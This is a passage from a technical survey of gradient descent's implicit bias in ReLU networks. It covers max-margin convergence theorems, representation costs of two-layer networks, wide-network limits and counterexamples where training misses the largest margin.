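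If the total loss is below the threshold, the loss on each example is too, so the network classifies the whole training set correctly. But a network can classify every example correctly while its total loss is still above the threshold, because the losses add up. With 50,000 images and the cross-entropy loss, the average loss per image has to fall below about 0.000014 to meet the condition. In the long CIFAR-10 run by Soudry and colleagues, the training error reached zero but the average loss never got that low.

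Training may never get this far. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, study a network with two ReLUs that must separate the middle of three points on a line from the outer two. If both ReLUs are inactive on all three points, gradient descent never reactivates them and can only adjust a constant output, so the loss cannot drop below $\log\tfrac{27}{4}\approx1.91$. However, other theorems guarantee that gradient descent fits the training data if the network is wide enough.

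From $t_0$ on, gradient flow drives the loss to zero and the norm of the weights to infinity. The direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ may have more than one limit point. A limit point is a direction that training approaches arbitrarily closely at arbitrarily late times. Every limit point is the direction of a KKT point of the max-margin problem, but that KKT point may not have the largest margin. The theorem has no condition on the width or the starting scale. Nacson and others independently proved a similar result the same year, but only for smooth networks and under the assumptions that the loss goes to zero and the direction converges.

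The version of the theorem for gradient descent with finite steps does not cover ReLU. It requires the network's output to be twice continuously differentiable in the weights (except where they are all zero), which holds for activations such as $z^2$. In such networks, a small enough step lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the squared gradient. In a ReLU network, a step can cross a kink, where the gradient jumps, and Lyu and Li knew of no comparable guarantee for that case.

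In *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, Schechtman and Schreuder (2025) extended the KKT result to ReLU networks trained by gradient descent or SGD with a constant step size. They assume that the normalised margin eventually stays above some positive value. For gradient flow, Lyu and Li derive this from the loss being low at a single point in training.

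### Why the smoothed margin never falls

Write $N$ for the number of examples, $\rho=\|\theta\|$ for the norm of the weights and $\hat\theta=\theta/\rho$ for their direction. For the exponential loss, the smoothed margin is

$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\log(1/\mathcal L)}{\rho^L},\qquad \mathcal L=\sum_{n=1}^N e^{-q_n}.$$

The largest term in the sum is $e^{-q_{\min}}$, so $\mathcal L$ lies between $e^{-q_{\min}}$ and $N$ times that. Taking logarithms gives

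$$\bar\gamma-\frac{\log N}{\rho^L}\;\le\;\tilde\gamma\;\le\;\bar\gamma ,$$

and the two margins agree in the limit as the norm grows. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) relies on the same kind of approximation for two other optimisers.

The smoothing is necessary because the normalised margin itself can fall for a while. Suppose a linear classifier has one training example at $(1,0)$ and a hundred at $(0,1)$, with labels absorbed into the inputs, and gradient flow passes through $w=(6,6.5)$. The hundred examples dominate the gradient, so $w$ moves almost straight up. By the time $w_2$ reaches 7, the normalised margin has dropped from 0.678 to 0.651, while the smoothed margin has risen from 0.212 to 0.257.

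The proof begins with the growth of the norm. Differentiating $q_n(c\theta)=c^Lq_n(\theta)$ with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives

$$\theta\cdot\nabla q_n=L\,q_n ,$$

which is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. (At a kink, the same identity holds for every element of the Clarke subdifferential.) Gradient flow moves the weights with velocity $\sum_n e^{-q_n}\nabla q_n$, and so

$$\frac12\frac{d\rho^2}{dt}=\theta\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt}=L\nu,\qquad \nu=\sum_n e^{-q_n}q_n .$$

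Every $q_n$ is at least $\log(1/\mathcal L)$, so $\nu\ge\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)$. After $t_0$ the loss is below 1, so this bound is positive and the norm grows.

Next, split the velocity into a radial part, which lengthens $\theta$, and a tangential part, which turns it. The radial part has size $d\rho/dt=L\nu/\rho$, and the tangential part has size $\rho\,\|d\hat\theta/dt\|$. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squares add up:

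$$-\frac{d\mathcal L}{dt}=\frac{L^2\nu^2}{\rho^2}+\rho^2\left\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt}\right\|^2 .$$

The logarithm of the smoothed margin changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma=\frac{-d\mathcal L/dt}{\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)}-\frac{L^2\nu}{\rho^2} .$$

Replacing the denominator $\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)$ with $\nu$, which is at least as large, can only lower the right-hand side. The radial part of the loss decrease then contributes exactly $L^2\nu/\rho^2$ and cancels the last term. Only the turning remains:

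$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\rho^2}{\nu}\left\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt}\right\|^2\;\ge\;0 .$$

The smoothed margin therefore never decreases, and it increases whenever the direction changes. The proof for the logistic loss is the same, except that $\log(1/\mathcal L)$ is replaced by the inverse of the loss function applied to $\mathcal L$.

### From a rising margin to a KKT point

The smoothed margin cannot rise for ever, because the normalised margin has a finite maximum over all directions. The norm does grow for ever, so $\log\rho$ can measure the progress of training in place of $t$. The inequality then becomes

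$$\frac{d\log\tilde\gamma}{d\log\rho}\;\ge\;L\left\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\log\rho}\right\|^2 .$$

The total increase of $\log\tilde\gamma$ is finite while $\log\rho$ goes to infinity. There must therefore be arbitrarily late moments when the direction hardly turns per unit of $\log\rho$. At such a moment the velocity is nearly parallel to $\theta$ itself, and so

$$\theta\approx\sum_n\lambda_n\nabla q_n\qquad\text{with }\lambda_n\text{ proportional to }e^{-q_n} .$$

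This means the first KKT condition approximately holds. The second condition, on the multipliers, holds in the limit because, as in the linear case, growing weights suppress the relative contribution of every example whose margin is not the smallest. Lyu and Li show that training passes through approximate KKT points close to every limit direction, and that these points converge to an exact one.

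They also bound how long this takes. To satisfy the first condition with an error of at most $\epsilon$, $\log\rho$ may have to increase by an amount of order $1/\epsilon^2$. Since $\rho^L$ grows only like $\log t$, the bound on the training time is doubly exponential in $1/\epsilon^2$. Training may come close to a KKT point much sooner, but the bound is far too weak to guarantee this in a run of realistic length.

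Linearising the network at the limit direction $\bar\theta$ gives a linear classifier whose inputs are the gradients $\nabla_\theta f(\bar\theta;x_n)$. Because $\bar\theta$ is a KKT point, it is the max-margin direction of this classifier. The same is true in the kernel regime, except that the gradients there are taken at the start of training, so one can compute the solution in advance. Here they are taken at the end of training, so one cannot use them to predict which direction training will converge to.

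### How depth changes the rates

A rough calculation shows how fast the loss falls and the norm grows. Suppose that the direction has settled and that a single example with score $q=\gamma\rho^L$ dominates the loss. The gradient of its score points along $\theta$ and, by Euler's theorem, has length $Lq/\rho$. Gradient flow increases the score at a rate of $e^{-q}$ times the square of that length:

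$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\Big(\frac{Lq}{\rho}\Big)^2e^{-q}=L^2\gamma^{2/L}\,q^{\,2-2/L}\,e^{-q} .$$

It follows that $q$ is close to $\log t$ and that $e^q$ grows slightly faster than $t$. Up to constant factors,

$$\|\theta(t)\|\sim(\log t)^{1/L},\qquad \mathcal L(t)\sim\frac{1}{t\,(\log t)^{2-2/L}} .$$

Lyu and Li prove these rates under the assumptions of the theorem, with matching upper and lower bounds. At $L=1$ they are the $\log t and $1/t$ rates known for linear classifiers. The table evaluates both formulas with all constants set to 1, so the growth along each row is meaningful, but comparisons between rows are only a rough guide.

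| Depth $L$ | Norm at $t=10^3$ | Norm at $t=10^6$ | Norm at $t=10^{12}$ | Loss at $t=10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 27.6 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 0.00000007 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.30 | 1.39 | 0.000000009 |

Squaring the training time doubles $\log t$, which multiplies the norm by 2 at depth 1, 1.41 at depth 2 and 1.07 at depth 10. According to the formula, a network of depth 10 trained to $t=10^3$ would have to continue to $t=10^{3072}$ to double its norm.

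The scores of a deep network grow as fast as those of a shallow one even though its weights barely grow, because $\rho^L$ is of order $\log t$ at every depth. Depth also does not help the smoothed margin approach the true one, since their difference is at most $\log N/\rho^L$, and this bound shrinks like $1/\log t$ whatever $L$ is. The loss does fall faster in deeper networks, because the gradient of a score grows with the weights, whereas in a linear classifier it is the fixed input. But the improvement over $1/t$ is always less than a factor of order $(\log t)^2$.

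### Whether the direction converges

Lyu and Li's theorem describes the limit points of the parameter direction, and there can be more than one. The smoothed margin could converge while the direction kept turning forever, provided that each turn increased the margin by less than the one before. Lyu and Li constructed an example of this based on the "Mexican hat", a known counterexample from optimisation theory.

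The construction has three parameters $(x,y,z)$, and every training example has the same score

$$q=\rho^L\big(1-f(x/\rho,\,y/\rho)\big).$$

Here $f$ is a smooth bump over the unit disc, with a groove that spirals outward to the rim, where $f=0$. In polar coordinates $(r,\varphi)$ on the disc, gradient flow that starts on the curve $\varphi=1/(1-r^2)$ stays on it and moves outward. The curve has made about 8 turns by $r=0.99$ and about 80 by $r=0.999$. On this curve $f$ equals $e^{-\varphi}$, so each turn reduces the shortfall in margin by a factor of $e^{2\pi}\approx535$. The margin converges, and every point on the rim is a KKT point, but the direction keeps circling and does not converge to any of them.

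This network is homogeneous and infinitely differentiable away from the origin, so smoothness does not prevent the circling. The circling is too slow to observe in any real run, since $\varphi$ grows roughly like $\log\log\log t$. Still, the example means that a proof of directional convergence needs some property that ReLU networks have and this function lacks.

Ji and Telgarsky found such a property in 2020. They require the network to be definable in an o-minimal structure, which rules out endless oscillation. Any definable set of points on a line consists of finitely many intervals and single points. A spiral with infinitely many turns crosses a line through its centre at infinitely many separate points, so it is not definable. Functions built in finitely many steps from polynomials, exponentials and maxima are definable, and these include ReLU networks with the logistic loss.

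For definable networks, Ji and Telgarsky bound the distance that the direction travels by the margin it gains. Let $\zeta$ be the length of the path that $\hat\theta$ has covered, and let $a$ be the limit of the smoothed margin. Late in training,

$$\frac{d\zeta}{dt}\;\le\;-c\,\frac{d}{dt}\Psi(a-\tilde\gamma)$$

for some constant $c>0$ and an increasing function $\Psi$ with $\Psi(0)=0$. Integrating both sides shows that the remaining length is at most $c\,\Psi(a-\tilde\gamma)$. A path of finite length has an endpoint, so the direction converges. (No such $\Psi$ exists for the Mexican hat, where the shortfall goes to zero but the remaining length is always infinite.) Inequalities of this kind already existed, but the known versions excluded either ReLU or the exponential function, and Ji and Telgarsky had to prove new ones.

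Because the direction of the parameters converges, the normalised score of every training example converges too, not only the smallest score. Together with Lyu and Li's theorem, directional convergence implies that gradient flow on a ReLU network converges in direction to a single KKT point.

Ji and Telgarsky also prove that the negative gradient of the loss converges to the same direction as the weights. Lyu and Li had shown this only along a sequence of late times. Between those times, the angle between the negative gradient and the weights could have grown again, because the margin is a minimum over several scores, and its gradient can jump when a different example has the smallest score. The alignment result requires the gradients of the scores to be continuous, which is true for squared ReLU but not for ReLU.

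In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the normalised scores of the training images stabilised in both a bias-free AlexNet of order 5 and a standard DenseNet. The theorem does not cover the DenseNet, because it has biases and skip connections. The proof also does not cover SGD, which both runs used.

A network can converge long after it has fitted the data. Ji and Telgarsky trained a two-layer squared-ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units on points in the plane, and its decision regions kept changing well after it had classified every point correctly. Even at that width, the regions did not come close to those of the max-margin classifier in the kernel regime.

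### Longer training on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Lyu and Li tested whether the normalised margin grows in ordinary convolutional networks. They trained a four-layer network on MNIST using SGD, once with all its biases and once with biases only in the first layer, which keeps the network homogeneous. For these measurements they divided the margin by the product of the layers' norms instead of by $\|\theta\|^L$. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, both networks fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. The normalised margin then kept growing slowly, reaching only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs.

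For gradient descent, the $t$ in the rates is the sum of the step sizes, so larger steps reach the late stages of training sooner. The steps can safely grow because the curvature of the loss shrinks along with the loss. Lyu and Li therefore divided the learning rate by the current training loss and adjusted the remaining factor after each epoch according to whether the loss had fallen. After 10,000 epochs, the normalised margin was about 0.0012, more than six times as large as with the constant rate.

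The table follows the network without later biases under this schedule.

| Epoch | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The last loss is far below the smallest positive number that standard double-precision arithmetic can represent, so Lyu and Li had to compute each loss relative to that of the previous epoch. The margin grew about 21-fold over these checkpoints, while test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. Known generalisation bounds improve as the margin grows, and Lyu and Li left open why the measured accuracy did not. On CIFAR-10, the margin of a modified VGG network (a deeper convolutional classifier) also grew under both schedules, and test accuracy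 again hardly changed late in training.

Longer training improved robustness, which is the distance from an image to the nearest point the network misclassifies. A training image's robustness is at least its normalised margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the normalised network's output can change with the input. Lyu and Li attacked the five MNIST checkpoints with a standard method and counted the images that stayed correctly classified under perturbations of a given Euclidean length.

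On the training set, later checkpoints were more robust to perturbations of length below about 0.3. For larger perturbations, the last checkpoint was little or no more robust than the three before it in some ranges, though it was always clearly more robust than the first. On the test set, the five checkpoints were almost equally robust to perturbations of length below about 0.2. Above that, robustness increased from the first checkpoint to the fourth. Robustness did not grow in proportion to the margin, possibly because the Lipschitz constant also changes during training.

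The boundary can approach its most robust position very slowly even in a tiny network. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study the network $\sigma(w_1x+b_1)-\sigma(w_2x+b_2)$ with one negative example at $-1$ and one positive example at $1$. The most robust boundary is at 0. They prove that gradient descent converges to it, but that the gap to the best robustness is of order $1/\log t$ for almost every start that already classifies both examples correctly. (In their simulations, only 2,368 of 10,000 random starts ever reached a low loss.)

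Once each neuron is active only on its own example, the boundary lies at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2} .$$

The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting weights, and the denominator grows only like $\log t$. If training starts from $w_1=2.8$, $w_2=-0.3$ and zero biases, the boundary is initially at 0. Gradient flow moves it out to about 0.20, then back to only 0.15 by $t=1{,}000$ and 0.08 by $t=1{,}000{,}000$. The slow growth of the norm does not by itself prove that the boundary returns slowly, because fast-moving biases could have shifted it to 0 much sooner.

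## 2019 to 2020: which functions have small norm in a two-layer ReLU network

The margin theorem describes a trained network's weights, but the network's predictions depend only on the function those weights compute. Relating the two requires each function's representation cost, which is the smallest weight norm that can produce it. Theorists worked out this cost for two-layer ReLU networks in 2019, first for functions of one input and then for functions of many. In 2020, the same cost appeared in a theorem that gives conditions under which training brings a very wide network to the largest possible margin.

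### From squared weights to a sum of products

A two-layer network with biases computes

$$f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\sigma(u_j\cdot x+b_j)+c .$$

Each neuron can be rescaled like the single ReLU unit in the first section, with $b_j$ scaling along with $u_j$. If the norm leaves out the biases, the smallest share of the squared norm that neuron $j$ can have is again $2|v_j|\|u_j\|$. One can also rescale so that the incoming weights have length 1, which turns the outgoing weight into $a_j=v_j\|u_j\|$. After the best rescaling of every neuron,

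$$\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2=\sum_j|v_j|\,\|u_j\|=\sum_j|a_j| .$$

A squared penalty on the weights of both layers is equivalent to an $\ell_1$ penalty on the outgoing weights of neurons whose incoming weights have unit length, as Neyshabur and colleagues noticed in 2014.

Suppose the only training input is $(1,0)$, with target 1, and there are no biases. A unit neuron at an angle $\phi$ to the input outputs $\cos\phi$, so on its own it needs an outgoing weight of $1/\cos\phi$. The minimum-norm fit therefore puts all the weight on the direction $\phi=0$. If the incoming weights were fixed and the penalty were the sum of squared outgoing weights, the fit with the smallest penalty would use every active neuron, because splitting a weight of 1 between two nearly identical neurons halves the sum of squares.

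The $\ell_1$ penalty does not measure the number of neurons, so merging two copies of the same neuron does not reduce it. But some minimiser always has few neurons. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, note that $N$ training examples never require more than $N+1$ neurons, so results about unlimited width also describe the minimisers of finite networks that are wide enough.

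### One input: the total change of slope

With a single input, a unit neuron has the form $a\,\sigma(x-b)$ or $a\,\sigma(b-x)$. Either way, the slope rises by $a$ at the kink $b$, so the sum $\sum_j|a_j|$ is at least the total change in the slope of $f$. This total is $\int|f''|\,dx$, or the sum of the absolute jumps in slope if $f$ is piecewise linear.

There is a second lower bound. Far to the right only the neurons of the first form are active, and far to the left only those of the second. The sum of the two outer slopes, $f'(-\infty)+f'(\infty)$, is thus the total of the $a_j$ of the first form minus the total of the second, and its absolute value cannot exceed $\sum_j|a_j|$ either. Savarese and colleagues prove that the larger of the two bounds is the exact cost. Writing $C(f)$ for half the representation cost, with biases left out of the norm,

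$$C(f)=\max\left(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|f''(x)|\,dx,\ |f'(-\infty)+f'(\infty)|\right).$$

The boundary term matters for nearly straight functions. The line $f(x)=x$ has no kinks, but a ReLU network has to build it as $\sigma(x)-\sigma(-x)$, which has norm 2. A function can have small norm even if it needs infinitely many neurons. The smooth curve $\log(1+e^x)$, whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1, has norm 1, the same as the single neuron $\sigma(x)$.

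Now take the three data points $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,3)$. Here are three exact fits.

| Fit | Outer slopes | Total change of slope | $C(f)$ | $f(0.5)$ | $f(4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma(x)+\sigma(x-1)$ | 0 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 7 |
| $2\,\sigma(x-\tfrac12)$ | 0 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| $2+\sigma(x-1)-\sigma(2-x)$ | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |

No fit has a smaller norm. The slope has to average 1 between the first two points and 2 between the last two. If the outer slopes are $p$ and $q$, the total change in slope is at least $|1-p|+1+|2-q|\ge4-(p+q)$, while the boundary term is $|p+q|$, so the two cannot both be below 2. All three functions therefore have minimum norm, even though they disagree at $x=0.5$ and at $x=4$. Infinitely many other fits have the same norm, including every convex curve through the points whose slope runs from 0 to 2. Minimizing the norm does rule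 out needless wiggles, since any fit that also passes through $(0.5,1)$ has norm at least 4.

Savarese and colleagues show that joining the data points with straight lines always gives a minimum-norm fit, given suitable slopes at the two ends. They trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on ten points, using a very weak weight penalty. Both networks reached the minimum norm, 4.35, but learned visibly different functions.

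*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes all the functions that tie for the smallest norm when the network has an extra linear term $ax+b$ that is not counted in the norm. The boundary term then disappears, and the three points above have a single minimum-norm fit, which bends only at $x=1$. Adding a fourth point at $(3,6)$ brings the ties back, because the data now bend upward at both $x=1$ and $x=2$. Between those two points, the function can follow any convex curve that stays below the straight line joining them and above the extensions of the outer segments. At $x=1.5$ its value can range from 1.5 to 2. If the data bend in opposite directions at two neighbouring points, the function must be straight between them.

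None of these fits is steeper than the steepest segment between neighbouring data points. If the data are $m$ evenly spaced samples of a function on $[0,1]$ whose slope never exceeds $S$, every such fit is therefore within $2S/m$ of the true function. *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data* (Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than one fit usually has the minimum norm, and gives a formula for the smallest number of kinks that a minimum-norm fit can have.

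Counting the biases in the norm breaks the ties. A unit neuron with its kink at $x$ has a bias of size $|x|$, so its incoming weight and bias together have length $\sqrt{1+x^2}$. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, prove that the cost becomes

$$\int\sqrt{1+x^2}\,|f''(x)|\,dx ,$$

and that the cheapest fit is then unique and has few kinks. For the four points, again with a free linear term, two kinks of size 1 at $x=1$ and $x=2$ cost $\sqrt2+\sqrt5\approx3.65$. One kink of size 2 at $x=1.5$ costs $2\sqrt{3.25}\approx3.61$, and it is the minimum. In the margin theorem of Lyu and Li, first-layer biases are part of the parameter norm, so the weighted cost is the closer match to it.

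### Many inputs

With $d$ inputs, the kink of a neuron is a hyperplane $w\cdot x=b$, and the hyperplanes of different neurons cross. To find the cost of a function, one has to work out how much weight each hyperplane carries. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, do this with the Radon transform $\mathcal Rf(w,b)$, the integral of $f$ over the hyperplane $w\cdot x=b$. (CT scanners rely on the same transform to reconstruct an image from sums along lines.) For odd $d$, a linear term that costs nothing, and a function that is smooth enough and vanishes fast enough at infinity,

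$$C(f)=\frac{1}{2(2\pi)^{d-1}}\int_{\|w\|=1}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left|\frac{\partial^{d+1}}{\partial b^{d+1}}\,\mathcal Rf(w,b)\right|db\,dw .$$

In one dimension a hyperplane is a single point, and the formula reduces to $\int|f''|\,dx$. Ongie and colleagues extend the definition to functions with kinks, where these derivatives do not exist in the ordinary sense. If the linear term is also penalized, the minimum norm increases by at most twice the length of the function's average gradient far from the origin.

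Squeezing a function toward the origin by a factor of 10 multiplies its norm by 10, so minimizing the norm discourages fitting the data with a narrow spike at each example. Because the norm involves a derivative of order $d+1$, functions with small norm also have to be smoother in higher dimensions. The bump $(1-\|x\|^2)^2$, set to zero outside the unit ball, has finite norm with three inputs and infinite norm with five.

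Some simple functions of only two inputs cannot be represented by a two-layer network of bounded norm at any width. One example is the pyramid $\max(0,\,1-|x_1|-|x_2|)$, which a small three-layer network computes exactly. Ongie and colleagues conjectured that a two-layer network of bounded norm can represent a continuous piecewise linear function only if some finite-width two-layer network computes it exactly. *Piecewise Linear Functions Representable with Infinite Width Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves this conjecture.

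Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, turned from the cost of a given function to the problem of fitting data. They minimise a convex measure of misfit plus $C(f)$ over all functions of finite cost, with the linear term free. Some solution is always a ReLU network with at most $N-d-1$ neurons plus a linear function. For 1,000 examples with 10 inputs, that is 989 neurons. (Results of this kind are called representer theorems, after a classical one for kernel methods.)

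If a network has at least that many neurons, the best weights under ordinary weight decay, applied to everything except the biases and the linear term, solve the same problem. Parhi and Nowak also bound the gap between training and test loss for networks with $\sum_j|v_j|\|u_j\|\le B$. The bound grows in proportion to $B$, shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, and does not depend on the number of neurons. *What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn?* (Parhi and Nowak, 2021) extended the representer theorem to deep networks.

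These theorems are about minimisers. For regression, Hanin calls it plausible but "by no means obvious" that gradient descent with a slowly vanishing weight penalty finds a minimum-norm fit, and leaves the question open.

### Training a very wide network

For classification there is a theorem about training itself, by Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*. They let the width go to infinity and follow the distribution of the neurons' parameters instead of each neuron separately. The corresponding max-margin problem is

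$$\max_f\ \min_n\ y_nf(x_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(f)\le1,$$

where $R$ is the representation cost with the biases counted. At depth 2 this cost is a norm, so averaging two functions that meet the constraint gives another that meets it, and the problem is convex. (Ongie and Parhi prove that convexity generally fails for deeper networks with at least two inputs and two outputs.)

The theorem concerns gradient flow on losses with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss. It assumes that the initial neurons cover every direction in parameter space, which a Gaussian initialisation ensures. It also assumes that the relative weights of the examples in the gradient converge during training, as does the distribution of the neurons over directions, with each neuron counted in proportion to its squared norm. The limit is then a global solution of the max-margin problem above, whereas Lyu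 and Li's theorem guarantees only a KKT point.

A rough argument shows where the improvement comes from. Let $p_n$ be the relative weight of example $n$, and let $\phi(\omega;x)$ be the output of a neuron whose parameters form the unit vector $\omega$. With time suitably rescaled, a neuron pointing in direction $\omega$ grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to

$$G(\omega)=\sum_n p_n\,y_n\,\phi(\omega;x_n).$$

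Once the $p_n$ have settled, the neurons in the directions with the largest $G$ outgrow all the others, so in the limit only those directions carry weight, as the optimality conditions of the convex problem require. At a KKT point of a finite network, each neuron's direction only has to be a stationary point of $G$, and a direction with larger $G$ may have no neuron. Starting with neurons in every direction rules this out. If all the neurons started out identical, they would stay identical, and the limit would usually not have the largest margin.

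The proof requires a differentiable activation, so it covers squared ReLU but not ReLU. Chizat and Bach give a version for ReLU that replaces the finite training set with a continuous distribution of inputs. This version requires a further convergence assumption, which they call "arguably too strong".

Training only the output layer leads to a different classifier. The theorem for linear classifiers then applies to the outgoing weights, so gradient descent maximises the margin relative to their Euclidean norm. In the limit of infinite width, this is a kernel margin. The Euclidean norm corresponds to the squared penalty from the one-example case, which spreads the weight over every active neuron.

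No kernel norm equals the two-layer norm. A kernel norm must satisfy $\|f+g\|^2+\|f-g\|^2=2\|f\|^2+2\|g\|^2$. Ongie and colleagues point out that if $f$ and $g$ are unit neurons with different kinks, each with two-layer norm 1, the left side is 8 and the right side is 4.

The difference should matter most when the label depends on only a few of many input coordinates. Suppose all input vectors have length at most $D$, and the two classes are still at least $\Delta$ apart after projection onto some $r$ dimensions. Chizat and Bach bound the test error of the max-margin classifier for the two-layer norm by a term of order $(D/\Delta)^{(r+3)/2}/\sqrt n$ for $n$ examples, though the actual exponent is very slightly larger. For the kernel classifier, they prove the bound only with $r=d$, the total number of coordinates. If 2 of 15 coordinates matter, the exponent is about 2.5 for the two-layer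 classifier and 9 for the kernel classifier. Both are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the kernel classifier does worse.

In experiments with ReLU networks of 1,000 hidden units, training both layers gave lower test error, averaged over 20 runs, than training only the output layer. The first two coordinates of each input lay in one of nine discs on a three-by-three grid, each disc had a random class, and the remaining coordinates were noise. Training both layers did better both when the number of examples varied with 15 input dimensions and when the number of dimensions varied with 256 examples. In a two-dimensional example with very large initial weights, the network first approached the max-margin classifier of its linearisation and only later the one for the two-layer norm.

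Nobody has proved that the two quantities in the theorem converge. Ji and Telgarsky's proof of directional convergence applies to networks with finitely many parameters, so it does not settle the infinite-width case. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, and no width at which a finite network comes close to the limit. Chizat and Bach obtain rates only for simplified training. If each neuron keeps its initial direction and only its length changes, the gap to the best margin available with those directions shrinks like $\log t/\sqrt t$ for suitable step sizes. But a network with fixed directions may need exponentially many neurons to represent a function that a few neurons with trainable directions can represent. Six years later, Liang and colleagues write that the conditions under which training converges to minimum-norm or maximum-margin solutions are still largely open.

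## 2021 to 2026: whether training reaches the largest margin

Once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow on a homogeneous ReLU network converges in direction to a KKT point of the max-margin problem, but that point need not have the largest margin. Since 2021, several groups have worked out when it does.

The KKT conditions rule out any small change to the weights that keeps every margin at 1 or more and lowers the norm in proportion to the size of the change. In a convex problem this rules out every better solution, because moving straight toward one would be such a change. A network's constraints are not convex, since its scores contain products of weights from different layers. As in the two-layer example in the first section, raising two zero weights together can lower the norm in proportion to the square of the change, which the KKT conditions do not rule out.

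### A neuron that never switches on

Vardi and colleagues showed that a ReLU network with two hidden neurons can end at such a point after training on just two examples. The inputs are $x_1=(1,\tfrac14)$ and $x_2=(-1,\tfrac14)$, both with label $+1$. Suppose that the first neuron starts out active on both inputs, with a positive outgoing weight, and that the second starts out inactive on both. The second neuron then has zero gradient, so its weights never change. The first neuron has to fit both examples alone, and its weights grow without bound. After division by the growing norm, the second neuron's weights go to zero. Scaled to a margin of 1, the limit is

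$$w_1=(0,2),\quad v_1=2,\quad w_2=(0,0),\quad v_2=0,$$

with a squared norm of 8.

Fitting the data this way requires a large norm, because $w_1$ is nearly perpendicular to both inputs. If each neuron fit one example and pointed in its direction, the squared norm would be $4/\|x_1\|\approx3.88$, which is the global optimum. The normalised margin at depth 2 is the inverse of the squared norm here, so training reaches a margin of 0.125, less than half the maximum of 0.258.

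The limit is not even a local optimum. Tilting $w_1$ slightly, to $(0.01,\,1.96)$, keeps the score of $x_1$ at 1 and lowers the score of $x_2$ to 0.96. This reduces the squared norm by 0.158, and the second neuron can supply the missing 0.04 while adding only 0.078, so the total falls from 8 to 7.92. Smaller tilts also lower the total. The limit still satisfies the KKT conditions because $w_2$ and $v_2$ are both zero.

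If the starting weights have no preferred direction, then about 0.6% of the time one neuron starts active on both inputs with a positive outgoing weight and the other starts inactive on both. The problem persists when the two inputs move slightly, and it grows without bound as they approach opposite directions. With inputs $(\pm1,\,0.01)$, for example, the squared norm at the end of training is 50 times the optimum.

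### Results by architecture

Vardi and colleagues asked the same question for several architectures trained by gradient flow with the exponential or logistic loss. The table lists the guarantees about the limit that hold once training reaches a low enough loss. "Non-zero inputs" means that no hidden neuron receives an input of exactly zero on any training example.

| Network and condition on the limit | Linear | ReLU |
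|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Global optimum at any depth | May not be a local optimum |
| Depth 2, no shared weights, no neuron with all-zero incoming weights | Global optimum | May not be a local optimum |
| Depth 2, no shared weights, non-zero inputs | Global optimum | Local optimum, may not be global |
| Depth 2, shared weights, non-zero inputs | May not be a local optimum | May not be a local optimum |
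| Depth 3 or more, no shared weights, non-zero inputs | May not be a local optimum unless fully connected | May not be a local optimum |
| One layer at a time, any depth | Global optimum | May not be a local optimum |
| One layer at a time, any depth, non-zero inputs | Global optimum | Local optimum, may not be global |

The positive result for linear networks of depth 2 comes from a change of variables. With $u_j=v_jw_j$, the problem becomes minimising $\sum_j\|u_j\|$ under linear constraints, which is convex. If no neuron has vanished, a KKT point in the weights is also a KKT point of this convex problem. For a vanished neuron, the convex problem also requires that bringing it back would not lower the objective, a requirement missing from the KKT conditions on the weights. Vardi and colleagues argue that the result is useful because gradient descent in practice often ends without vanished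 neurons.

In a ReLU network, a neuron can have non-zero weights and still be at its kink on some example. If no neuron is at its kink on any example, a small enough change to the weights switches no neuron on or off. The network then behaves like a linear one near the limit, and the limit is a local optimum. A different pattern of active neurons may still be better. In the two-example problem, two identical neurons that both start active on both inputs stay identical, and training again ends at a squared norm of 8. This limit is a local optimum, but the global optimum still has a squared norm of 3.88.

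The guarantee for non-zero inputs fails from depth 3 on. The counterexample is a diagonal network of depth $L$ with the single input $(1,1)$, whose weights all start at 1. Symmetry keeps the two coordinates equal, so training ends at the predictor $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Its squared parameter norm is $2L\cdot2^{-2/L}$, compared with $L$ for the sparse predictor $(1,0)$. The two squared norms are equal at depth 2, but they are 3.78 and 3 at depth 3, and 17.4 and 10 at depth 10. From depth 3 on, even a small shift from one coordinate of the predictor to the other lowers the norm.

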